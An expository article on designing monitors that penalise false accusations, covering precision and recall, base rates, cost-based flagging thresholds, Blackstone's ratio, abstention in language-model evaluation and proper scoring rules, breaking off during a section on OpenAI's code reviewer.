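# Penalising false accusations: precision, recall and the design of monitoring

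## Flags, errors and base rates

A monitor is a person, program or institution that observes a group of agents and decides which of them to flag. A flag is a statement that a particular agent has committed a violation. Monitors include tax offices that pick out returns as fraudulent, speed cameras, criminal courts and programs that watch computer networks for intruders. They all work from imperfect evidence, so they make two kinds of mistake, flagging agents who did nothing wrong and failing to flag agents who committed violations. A designer penalises false accusations by including a penalty for the first kind in the rule used to score, pay or train the monitor.

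A penalty for false accusations is hard to do without, because a score that counts only one kind of mistake favours a useless policy. A monitor rewarded only for catching violators does best by flagging everyone, and one punished only for false accusations does best by flagging no one. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, pointed out both extremes for programs that detect break-ins on computer systems. A program that treats every event as an intrusion finds all the intrusions but raises a false alarm on every harmless event, while a program that never raises an alarm avoids false alarms but finds no intrusions.

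### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

A decision about one agent can end in four ways.

| | Monitor flags the agent | Monitor does not flag the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is a violator | Correct flag (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| Agent is innocent | False accusation (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

Counting these outcomes over a whole population gives the rates that designers use:

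- Recall, or the detection rate, is the number of correct flags divided by the number of violators.
- The false-positive rate is the number of false accusations divided by the number of innocent agents.
- Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags.
- The base rate is the number of violators divided by the number of all monitored agents.

Most monitors assign each agent a suspicion score rather than a yes or no, and flag agents whose scores are above a chosen threshold. The evidence determines how well the scores separate violators from innocents, wherever the threshold is set.

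The share of innocent agents who are flagged is different from the share of flags that are wrong. Both start from the number of false accusations, but the first divides it by the number of innocent agents and the second by the number of flags. Where violators are rare, innocent agents vastly outnumber flags, so the first share can be small even when the second is large. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, applied to a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1%, or 9,999, also test positive. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick, although the test is wrong for only 1% of healthy people. Overlooking the rarity of the condition when interpreting such a result is called the base-rate fallacy,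 and Axelsson admitted that the answer had surprised him too.

### A monitor of 10,000 agents

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a monitor watches 10,000 agents, of whom 100 are violators (a base rate of 1%). It gives each agent a suspicion score. Scores are normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for innocent agents and 2 for violators. The two distributions overlap, so no threshold separates the groups perfectly.

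With the cutoff at 2, the violators' mean score, the monitor catches 50 violators and misses 50. An innocent agent has about a 2.3% chance of scoring above 2, and there are 9,900 innocent agents, so the monitor wrongly flags about 225 of them. Of its roughly 275 flags, 50 are correct, which gives a precision of about 18%. The designer could truthfully report either that the monitor leaves almost 98% of innocent agents alone or that more than four in five of its flags are false accusations.

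Moving the cutoff changes all of these figures together.

| Cutoff | Violators caught | Innocents flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 4,950 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 84 | 1,571 | 84% | 16% | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 225 | 50% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 3 | 16 | 13 | 16% | 0.13% | 54% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 2% | 0.003% | 88% |

These are expected numbers, which is why the last row includes a third of an innocent agent. As the cutoff falls, each additional violator caught comes with more false accusations. Lowering the cutoff from 3 to 2 catches 34 more violators but adds about 212 false accusations, roughly six for each. Lowering it again from 2 to 1 catches another 34 but adds about 1,345 false accusations, nearly forty for each. A penalty on false accusations pushes the cutoff up.

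### Two curves from one threshold

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible cutoff. It runs from the corner where the monitor flags no one, with both rates at 0, to the corner where it flags everyone, with both at 1. In the example it climbs steeply at first, reaching 50% recall at a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and then flattens. A monitor that flagged agents at random would move along the straight diagonal between the corners, because it would flag the same share of violators as of innocents. Axelsson added that the curve of a sensible detector has no dips. Choosing at random between two cutoffs, with suitable odds, can reach any point on the straight line joining them, so wherever the curve sags below that line, this random choice gives higher recall at the same false-positive rate.

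The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same cutoffs. In the example, precision falls from 88% at the strictest cutoff in the table to 2% at the loosest. The curve ends at 1% because a monitor that flags everyone has a precision equal to the base rate.

Only the second curve depends on how common violators are. Recall is a proportion among violators alone and the false-positive rate a proportion among innocents alone, so doubling the number of innocent agents doubles the false accusations and leaves both rates where they were. Precision mixes the two groups in one denominator. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, wrote out the dependence, which in the terms used here is:

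precision = recall ÷ (recall + false-positive rate × innocents per violator)

With 99 innocents per violator and the cutoff at 2, precision is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.02275 × 99), or 18%. Precision changes with the base rate, even when the monitor stays equally good at telling violators from innocents. If 10% of a population of 10,000 are violators, the same monitor, with the same scores and cutoff, catches 500 of the 1,000 violators and wrongly flags about 205 of the 9,000 innocents, so precision rises to 71%. If only 0.1% are violators, it catches 5 of 10 and wrongly flags about 227 innocents, so precision drops to 2%.

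Williams checked the formula on simulated data. He trained a simple classifier to separate two clouds of points, measured its precision-recall curve on 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, and used the formula to predict the curve for a test set with only 500 positives. The prediction closely matched the measured curve, and he attributed the remaining gaps to the smaller sample. A precision figure from a test set with half its cases positive therefore has to be recomputed for a workplace or network where violators are one in a hundred. The recomputation assumes that violators in the field resemble those in the test. If violations became rarer because the clumsy violators gave up, those who remained would be harder to detect, and the ROC curve would shift too.

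### How low the false-positive rate has to go

Axelsson's main calculation shows how low the false-positive rate must be when intrusions are rare. He imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a recall of 70%, which he thought more realistic, the same false-positive rate gives a precision of 58%. If the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% at best, or roughly 50 false alarms for every real one.

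His inputs were assumptions, as he said himself, and the result depends on the unit of counting. Judging whole users instead of single log records changes both the base rate and the false-positive rate needed. But the pattern holds for users too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that when hackers are a small share of users, a user flagged by a good detector may still be more likely to be an ordinary user than a hacker. Acting on every signal is then expensive, and ignoring the signals makes the detector worthless.

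Low precision also affects the people who answer the alarms. Axelsson believed that a security officer who kept finding nothing would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate each one. He did not test this, but he cited lore from physical security that the best time to get past an ordinary alarm system is during the day, when the staff have grown used to false alarms. If he was right, false accusations also lower effective recall, because officers ignore correct flags along with false ones.

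### Which curve to read

Researchers disagree about which curve serves better when violators are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC plots can mislead when violators are rare because readers misinterpret specificity, the share of innocents whom the monitor correctly leaves alone. In the running example, specificity at a cutoff of 2 is 97.7%, and readers can easily mistake that for precision, the share of flags that are correct, which is only 18%. The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of a detector's quality, can mislead in the same way. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen violator scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent agent, which in the example is about 92% at any base rate, so it doesn't reveal the low precision.

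*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally the better measure for comparing models when positive cases are rare, although many people in machine learning have concluded that it is. The paper also shows that the measure can do harm, because it unduly favours improvements in subpopulations where positive cases are more frequent. A designer who used it to choose among monitors might therefore pick one that had improved mainly on the groups where violators are most common and had done little for the rest.

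Much of this dispute concerns the areas under the curves, which reduce a whole curve to one number. The two curves carry the same information once the base rate is known. According to *Resolving power* (2023), Davis and Goadrich showed in 2006 that the points on the two curves correspond one to one, since each point represents one set of the four counts. If one monitor's curve lies above another's throughout, both areas rank the two monitors alike. The areas can disagree only when the curves cross, and then the precision-recall area favours the monitor that does better at low false-positive rates. Designers worried about false accusations are often most interested in these low rates, but measurement is poorest there. *Resolving power* notes that a measured precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate in small samples with few positives. At a cutoff of 4, the example monitor flags only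 two or three agents, and a single innocent agent among three flagged lowers measured precision from 100% to 67%.

### No violation, or the wrong violator

An innocent agent can be flagged through two kinds of error, which the four outcomes do not distinguish. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, illustrates them with speeding. A camera may measure a car's speed wrongly and report a driver who kept to the limit. Or it may measure correctly while someone misreads the number plate, and the fine goes to a person who was not there. Lando calls the first a mistake about the act and the second a mistake about identity, and separates them because they affect deterrence differently. His first category also includes errors of degree, as when a court mistakes a robber's toy gun for a real one.

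Many people are wrongly convicted of crimes that never happened, and many others of crimes that someone else committed. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), from a project of three American universities, classed 51 of that year's 147 exonerations (35%) as no-crime cases, meaning that the crime behind the conviction never happened. For 2025 the share was 31 of 97 (32%), according to registry text reproduced in Levy's *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor* (2026). The supposed crime in such a case may have been an accident, an act of self-defence or a suicide. In Houston, scores of people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory had tested the substances, which turned out not to be illegal. In Los Angeles, Charlotte Pleytez and Lombardo Palacios were convicted of a murder that did happen, after a witness picked out the wrong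 people. They were sentenced to 50 years to life in 2009 and exonerated in 2024 on evidence that identified the real perpetrators.

The proportion of about a third covers only the errors that came to light, and may differ from the proportion among all wrongful convictions. Drug exonerations come in clusters when one officer's misconduct surfaces. In 2022, 99 of the 105 drug exonerations came from a single Illinois county. A person convicted of a crime that never happened also has no real culprit to point to, which may make the error harder to uncover.

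Obidzinski and Oytana (2016), in *How does the probability of convicting the wrong person affect the standard of evidence?*, stress in their definition that a mistake about identity produces two errors at once, because an innocent person is convicted of a crime and the person who committed it goes free. The monitor of 10,000 agents, by contrast, scores each agent separately, so its 225 false accusations cause none of its 50 misses, and a stricter cutoff reduces false accusations but increases misses. Suppose instead that a monitor starts from 100 known incidents, each the work of a different violator, and must name one agent for each. If it names the right agent 60 times, it has made 40 false accusations and 40 misses, and precision and recall are both 60%. Each name it corrects removes one false accusation and one miss. The trade-off returns only if the monitor may also leave an incident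 unsolved to avoid a doubtful accusation.

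## How a penalty for false accusations moves the threshold

Whether a lower cutoff is worth the extra false accusations depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Once a designer has assigned values to the outcomes, they can use decision theory to calculate the threshold from those values.

### From costs to a threshold

Let b be the gain from a correct flag, m the cost of a miss and c the cost of a false accusation, and count a correct pass as zero. Suppose that, given the evidence, an agent is guilty with probability p. Flagging this agent brings a gain of b with probability p and a cost of c with probability 1 − p. Leaving the agent alone brings a cost of m with probability p. Flagging therefore has the higher expected value when

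pb − (1 − p)c > −pm

Collecting the terms in p gives p(b + m) > (1 − p)c. The three values matter only through the penalty ratio, r = c ÷ (b + m), which compares the cost of a false accusation with the total gain from flagging a violator instead of missing one. In terms of r, the rule is:

flag when p > r ÷ (1 + r)

If r is 1, the monitor flags any agent who is more likely guilty than innocent. If r is 9, it flags only agents who are at least 90% likely to be guilty.

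Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the general form of this threshold for programs that sort cases into two classes. He also warned that people who fill in the values often measure them from different baselines. Suppose a violation does damage of 100, which a flag prevents. Compared with the situation before the decision, a miss loses 100 and a correct flag changes nothing, so b + m is 100. A designer who counts the damage both as the loss from a miss and as the benefit of a correct flag gets 200. This halves r, so the monitor flags too many people.

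The values can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank must decide whether to refuse a credit card transaction that may be fraudulent. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while approving it would have earned 2% of its value. Refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, while approving it loses the whole amount. For a $10 purchase, r is 0.67, so the bank should refuse when the chance of fraud exceeds 40%. For a $1,000 purchase, r is 0.04 and the threshold is about 4%, so the bank should refuse many transactions that are probably legitimate. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) handles such cases by giving each record its own threshold.

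### From a threshold to a strength of evidence

The rule so far takes the probability of guilt as given. That probability combines the evidence about the agent with the base rate, and it helps to separate the two. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence alone: it is how many times more probable the evidence is if the agent is guilty than if the agent is innocent. Bayes' theorem says that the odds of guilt after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The rule then becomes:

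flag when likelihood ratio > r × innocents per violator

At a base rate of 1% there are 99 innocents per violator, so even a monitor with r = 1 needs evidence 99 times as probable under guilt as under innocence to justify an accusation.

| Penalty ratio r | Flag above this probability of guilt | Likelihood ratio needed at a 1% base rate | At a 10% base rate | At a 50% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
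| 1 | 50% | 99 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 297 | 27 | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 891 | 81 | 9 |
| 99 | 99% | 9,801 | 891 | 99 |

In the running example, a suspicion score of 1 is equally likely in both groups, so the likelihood ratio there is 1. The ratio at a score of x is e^(2x − 2), so each further point multiplies it by about 7.4. A monitor with r = 1 should put its cutoff at a score of about 3.3, where the ratio reaches 99.

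| r | Cutoff | Violators caught | Innocents flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.15 | 44 | 158 | 44% | 22% |
| 1 | 3.30 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 9.7% | 67% |
| 10 | 4.45 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.7% | 94% |

In the middle row, the monitor lets 90 of the 100 violators go even though a false accusation counts as no worse than a miss. Most agents with scores between 2 and 3 are innocent, so flagging them would do more harm than good. Raising r from 0.1 to 1 spares about 153 innocent agents and gives up 34 correct flags. Raising it from 1 to 10 spares fewer than 5 innocent agents and gives up 9 of the remaining 10 correct flags.

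A monitor's probabilities depend on the base rate of violations in its training data, so they can be wrong in a population with a different base rate. Elkan worked out the correction, which assumes that guilty agents look the same in both populations and that innocent agents do too. Suppose a designer trains a monitor on data in which half the cases are violations, and it gives an agent a 90% probability of guilt, or odds of 9 to 1. In a population with 99 innocents per violator, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A designer who kept the 90% figure and set r at 3 would flag this agent, who has about a 92% chance of being innocent.

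*To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on decisions where some errors are worse than others, adds that the threshold needs calibrated probabilities. A monitor is calibrated if, among all the agents it rates 75% likely to be guilty, three quarters are guilty. Many programs' scores rank agents in roughly the right order but aren't calibrated. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each piece of evidence as independent and so tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding their cutoff by experiment. A designer can try each possible cutoff on labelled cases, add up the penalties for errors and keep the cutoff with the lowest total.

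Designers can also build the penalty into training. Standard learning programs are designed for accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Elkan proved that multiplying the number of innocent examples in the training data by r moves that threshold to r ÷ (1 + r), so counting each innocent example nine times raises it to 90%. But he advised against this for Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, the two common kinds of program he examined, because changing the mix of examples had little effect on what they learned. He recommended training on the data as they are and then applying the penalty to the resulting probabilities.

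### How a heavy penalty silences a monitor

With r = 10, the example monitor flags fewer than one agent in 10,000. With r = 99, its precision would be very high, but it would be almost useless because the whole population would have to be screened about sixty times to catch one violator.

The normal distributions in the example have no upper limit, so a score high enough to justify a flag is always possible, though it may be very rare. Real evidence often has a limit. Axelsson's medical test, for example, is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. A positive result is therefore 99 times as probable in a sick person as in a healthy one, and the test can't provide stronger evidence than that. At a base rate of 1%, a positive result raises the probability of sickness to 50%. If r is above 1, this is not enough to justify a flag, and the best policy is to flag no one. At Axelsson's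 base rate of one in 10,000, the same is true once r reaches about 0.01. In general, a monitor should flag no one when r exceeds the strongest likelihood ratio it can obtain divided by the number of innocents per violator.

*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) describes a program that classifies edits to the encyclopaedia as vandalism or legitimate. The paper sets the penalty for missing a vandal's edit at 1 and varies the penalty for a false accusation from 1 to 50. For a penalty of 30, the formula gives a threshold of about 97%, which would still allow some flags. But above that penalty, the threshold that worked best on the data was 100%, and the program no longer distinguished between edits. This was probably because some legitimate edits had scores very close to 100%, so no lower threshold was safe.

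A monitor can also flag no one even when there is no penalty for false accusations, because violators are rare in its training data. Elkan reports that when all classes but one are rare, C4.5, a popular program for learning decision trees, often prunes its tree so far that it puts every case in the common class. A designer who sees no flags therefore has to find out whether the penalty or the training is responsible.

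If r reflects the real harm of a false accusation and the evidence is weak, a monitor should flag no one, because flagging would do more harm than good. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, cites an extreme case from the legal scholar John Kaplan: if the punishment is too severe even for the guilty, a jury does best to acquit whatever the evidence. In the notation used here, b + m is then negative, and no threshold exists. A designer who wants flags from a silent monitor can look for stronger evidence or reduce the harm of a false accusation by attaching milder consequences to a flag. Lowering r without changing the consequences would only understate the harm.

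### Four ways to state the preference

Some designers set a penalty for each error, while others cap the false-positive rate, demand a minimum precision or maximise a combined score called F-beta. In a fixed population with fixed evidence, all four methods amount to choosing a cutoff, and each can produce any cutoff that another can, within limits for F-beta. If the base rate changes, methods that gave the same cutoff can give different ones.

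A false-alarm budget is a cap set in advance on the share of innocent agents whom the monitor may flag. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best way to use such a budget is to flag the agents with the highest likelihood ratios until it runs out. The argument for their lemma is short. Suppose the cutoff on the likelihood ratio is 50, and someone proposes a different rule with the same false-positive rate. The new rule must stop flagging some agents above the cutoff and start flagging some below it, with equal shares of the innocent population in both groups. The agents it drops include violators at more than 50 times the innocent share, and the agents it adds include violators at less than 50 times that share. So the new rule catches fewer violators. (When many agents share exactly the same likelihood ratio, the monitor may have to choose among them at random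 to use up the budget.)

A minimum precision caps the share of flags that are wrong. It suits people who act on flags and need to know how far they can trust one. But precision is an average, so strong flags can make up for weak ones. In the running example, with a minimum of 90%, the least suspicious flagged agent has only an 84% probability of guilt. If a batch of obvious violators joined the population, the monitor could flag more doubtful cases and still meet the target, even though nothing about those cases had changed.

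The F-beta score combines precision and recall in one number:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, F-beta is the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. A smaller β gives more weight to precision. In counts, F-beta is (1 + β²) × correct flags / (β² × violators + all flags). Flagging one more agent, guilty with probability p, adds (1 + β²)p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises the score only if p is greater than the current score divided by 1 + β². The threshold that maximises F-beta is therefore the highest achievable F-beta divided by 1 + β².

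The implied penalty thus depends on how good the monitor is. A designer might set β at 0.5 because the formula then weighs a false accusation four times as heavily as a miss. In the running example the highest achievable score is 0.37, so the threshold is 0.37 ÷ 1.25, or about 30%. That threshold corresponds to an r of 0.42, not 4. Weaker evidence would lower the best score, and the monitor would then accuse people at a lower probability of guilt. F-beta is therefore a poor way to express concern for the innocent, though it remains convenient for summarising and comparing detectors.

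The table shows four monitors as the base rate rises from 1% to 10% in a population of 10,000. Each designer keeps the same rule but resets the cutoff for the new base rate.

| Rule | Base rate | Cutoff | Recall | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per error, r = 1 | 1% | 3.30 | 9.7% | 5 | 67% |
| | 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 161 | 74% |
| False-alarm budget of 0.1% | 1% | 3.09 | 14% | 10 | 58% |
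| | 10% | 3.09 | 14% | 9 | 94% |
| Minimum precision of 90% | 1% | 4.12 | 1.7% | 0.2 | 90% |
| | 10% | 2.79 | 22% | 24 | 90% |
| Highest F1 score | 1% | 2.47 | 32% | 67 | 32% |
| | 10% | 1.69 | 62% | 410 | 60% |

When each error carries a penalty, the monitor flags much more readily if violators are more common, because the same score then implies a higher probability of a violation. An innocent agent's chance of being falsely accused rises from about 0.05% to 1.8%, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. This keeps the total penalty as low as the evidence allows, but exposes innocent members of a high-violation group to a greater risk of false accusation.

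The budget protects innocent agents equally in both populations because the cutoff is the same, but it values harm inconsistently. A cutoff of 3.09 is right for an r of 0.66 when the base rate is 1%, and for an r of 7.3 when it is 10%. If violations disappeared, the monitor would still flag about ten in every 10,000 agents, all of them innocent. A monitor with a penalty per error or a minimum precision would stop flagging as violations disappeared, provided that someone noticed the change and updated the base rate.

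That last condition is a practical reason to use a budget. A designer can apply it using only examples of innocent behaviour, while the other three rules also need the base rate, which is hard to know when violators hide. A very small false-positive rate is also hard to estimate, but that problem belongs to the testing of the finished monitor. Where the base rate is known and a false accusation does about the same harm in every population, a cost per error is the most consistent choice. A budget fits better where the institution has promised innocent people something about their risk of being accused.

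### Abstaining and negative marking

A monitor that can only flag or pass an agent treats one it is unsure about like one it has cleared. Some exams distinguish uncertainty from a definite answer by deducting marks for wrong answers but not for blanks, as earlier versions of the American SAT did and India's JEE entrance exam does.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed the same for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Most tests that developers use give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than answering "I don't know", and usually scores better. The paper argued that this is why models keep confidently stating plausible falsehoods.

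Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) from answering, which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t. This is the flagging rule with b = 1 and m = 0, so the deduction is r itself. A target of 50% goes with a deduction of 1 and a target of 90% with a deduction of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a deduction of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

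Telling the model the penalty matters as much as applying it. No single policy is best for every penalty, and a model that is not told the penalty cannot adjust its caution to suit. If the instructions state the penalty, one model can do well at every level by becoming more cautious as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues called this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing the share of wrong answers at different penalties, without asking the model for a probability.

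In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 4,326 short factual questions. The ranking of two older OpenAI models depends on the scoring. With no instructions about penalties, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini is better on accuracy, but with one point off for each mistake it would score about −56 per hundred questions, against about −5 for GPT-5-mini.

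The main experiment tested a precaution in which each of four larger models answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the precaution lowered every model's score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four, fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the instructions announced a penalty of 1 for mistakes, the precaution raised every model's score, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55. So a penalty can make a developer want a safeguard that accuracy scoring would discourage.

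But the models did not respond to penalties as well as the theory assumes. They abstained more often as the announced penalty rose, yet at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the precaution, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. A penalty moves the threshold to the right place only if the monitor's confidence matches its accuracy. An overconfident monitor will keep making accusations that lower its score even when it applies the rule, because it overestimates how likely it is to be right.

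For a monitor of agents, abstaining usually means referring the case to someone who can investigate. Suppose the loss is 1 for missing a violator, 9 for a false accusation (so r = 9) and 0.3 for an investigation, which always finds the truth. For an agent with probability p of being a violator, the expected loss is 9(1 − p) from flagging, p from passing and 0.3 from referring. The monitor should therefore pass agents below 30%, flag those above about 97% and refer everyone in between. In the running example it would refer about 39 agents, of whom 19 are violators. Without the option to refer, it would catch fewer than one violator at the same penalty ratio. The result depends on investigations being accurate and adding little loss, but it shows how a monitor can still be useful when false accusations are heavily penalised.

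### Reporting a probability instead

A designer can also take the decision to flag away from the monitor. The monitor then reports a probability of guilt for each agent, and a court, manager or security team applies its own threshold. The difficulty is rewarding the monitor so that honest reporting is its best policy. Scoring rules that do this are called proper.

The Brier score is the most familiar proper scoring rule. The monitor's penalty is the squared difference between the probability it reports and the outcome, counting guilt as 1 and innocence as 0. If the monitor believes an agent is 70% likely to be guilty and reports 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 50% would raise this to 0.25, and reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30. For any belief p, the expected penalty is lowest when the monitor reports p.

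Charging the plain difference instead of its square would destroy this property. An honest report of 70% would then have an expected charge of 0.42, while a report of 100% would have an expected charge of only 0.30. The monitor could therefore lower its expected charge by reporting every suspicion above 50% as 100%. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, charges the negative logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to the true outcome, so a monitor that reports 100% for an innocent agent receives an infinite charge.

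Proper scoring contains no penalty ratio, and the Brier score can be understood as an average over all of them. Suppose a monitor is penalised for the mistakes it would cause at one threshold t, by t for each false accusation and 1 − t for each miss. Averaging these penalties evenly over every threshold from 0 to 100% gives half the Brier score. A monitor that scores well is therefore useful across a range of penalties. A team that can easily check a suspicion may act at 10%, while a court acts on the same report only above 95%, and neither needs a new monitor when its penalties change.

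The even averaging is also a weakness when violators are rare. A monitor that reported 1% for each of the 10,000 agents would have an average Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent, but it would not distinguish violators from other agents. Improvements in the narrow range of high suspicion, where accusations happen, barely change the score. Designers who know the penalty ratio can test the probabilities at the threshold it implies. Separating the report from the decision also assumes that whoever receives a probability understands it and applies a threshold that fits the actual consequences of errors.

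### Blackstone's ten guilty persons

The English jurist William Blackstone gave the best-known statement of a preference between the two errors when he wrote in the 1760s that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Matthew Hale had put the number of guilty persons at five a century earlier, and John Fortescue had put it at twenty. Benjamin Franklin later preferred a hundred.

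Many legal scholars have converted the maxim into a standard of proof. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then r is 10, and jurors should convict only when guilt is at least 91% likely. Hale's number would give a threshold of 83%, and Franklin's 99%. When the ratio compares how bad the two errors are, this is the threshold rule derived above, and it is sound.

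DeKay showed that a 91% threshold can lead to any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, including more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. The ratio depends on how accurately juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on what share of defendants are guilty. The threshold therefore doesn't guarantee the ten wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction that the maxim can seem to prescribe.

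The running example supports his claim. The table's second column gives the number of misses per false accusation for a monitor with r = 10. The third gives the threshold the monitor would need to make exactly ten misses per false accusation.

| Base rate | Misses per false accusation when r = 10 | Threshold that would give a ratio of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,300 | 42% |
| 50% | 36 | 82% |
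| 99% | 3 | 96% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 98% |

At a base rate of 1%, the monitor misses 99 violators and makes 0.04 false accusations. At 99.9%, only ten of the 10,000 agents are innocent, but the monitor flags nine of them because the prior probability of guilt is so high, and it misses about five violators. The ratio also depends on the quality of the evidence. With half the population guilty and r = 10, there are about 380 misses per false accusation when the group means are one point apart instead of two, and about 15 when they are four points apart.

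The ten-to-one exchange holds at the cutoff itself. Among agents whose probability of guilt is right at 91%, there are ten violators for each innocent, so raising the cutoff slightly lets ten violators go for each innocent it spares. The total numbers of missed violators and false accusations need not have the same ratio, because they also include agents far from the cutoff. If the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold does ensure at least ten correct flags for each false accusation, but Blackstone was comparing missed violators with false accusations.

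A designer who insisted on ten misses per false accusation would have to use the thresholds in the last column. Where 1% of agents are guilty, the monitor would flag agents that were more likely innocent than guilty, just to reduce the number of misses. DeKay concluded that the mistake is aiming for a particular ratio of errors, not using probability thresholds.

DeKay also defended a judge accused of confusing the two. In *In re Winship*, a 1970 case on the standard of proof, Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a lower standard in criminal trials would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones, and that the choice of standard should reflect the comparative harm of each error. A note in the *Harvard Law Review* interpreted this as saying that the purpose of requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt was to make wrongful acquittals far more common than wrongful convictions.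 DeKay read Harlan as claiming only that the standard affects the ratio of these errors, which is correct. In later cases the Supreme Court continued to weigh the harm of the errors without committing to a number.

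## Setting the penalty by what a flag triggers

The harm from a false accusation depends mostly on what people do with the flag. If a reviewer reads the agent's file for ten minutes and closes it, the innocent agent may never know, but if an employer dismisses someone over the same mistake, that person can lose their livelihood. A designer can estimate the penalty ratio by working out how each response affects an innocent agent and a violator.

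Some of these losses are easy to estimate. Review takes staff time whether the flag is right or wrong. Interrupted work can be measured in lost hours, and the loss from wrongful exclusion is at least what it would take to put the person back where they were. Lost trust is harder to estimate because the damage appears in other cases. Suppose a reader will receive 100 more correct flags, each worth an hour if the reader acts on it, and one false accusation lowers the chance of acting on each by half a percentage point. The loss is 100 × 60 × 0.005, or 30 minutes, which is six times as long as a five-minute check. A designer who counted only the checking time would set the penalty far too low.

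### One monitor, several thresholds

Suppose a company monitors accounts for data theft and can respond to suspicion in three ways. The table gives the loss from each response if the account holder is innocent and the gain if the holder is a thief, both compared with doing nothing.

| Response | Cost if innocent | Gain if guilty | Use above this probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the account's logs | $100 | $1,900 | 5% |
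| Freeze the account for a day | $1,100 | $5,900 | 20% |
| Dismiss the holder | $11,100 | $6,900 | 91% |

Each threshold comes from comparing a response with the next milder one. Freezing an account costs an innocent holder $1,000 more than reading the logs, and gains $4,000 more if the holder is a thief. The penalty ratio is therefore 0.25, which gives a threshold of 20%. The ratio for dismissal is 10, because it adds $10,000 of harm if the holder is innocent and only $1,000 of gain if the holder is a thief. The gain is small because the freeze has already prevented most of the damage.

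These thresholds make the monitor of 10,000 agents useful again, after it flagged fewer than one agent at a penalty ratio of 10. At the 5% threshold, it flags 57 of the 100 violators and 336 innocent agents, who all at least have their logs read. At the 20% threshold, it flags 27 violators and 46 innocent agents for a freeze. The evidence is good enough to decide whose logs to read, but it justifies dismissing almost no one.

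### OpenAI's code reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, applied this kind of pricing to a program that reviews software. Their employer, OpenAI, trained the reviewer as part of Codex, its system for writing code. Someone proposes a change to a codebase, and the reviewer comments on possible bugs. The team wanted comments that maximise

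chance the comment is correct × cost saved − cost of human verification − chance it is incorrect × cost of a false alarm

Verification appears separately because a developer has to check every comment, including the correct ones. Write S for the cost saved, V for verification and F for the further damage from a false alarm. A comment with probability p of being correct then has positive value when

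p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

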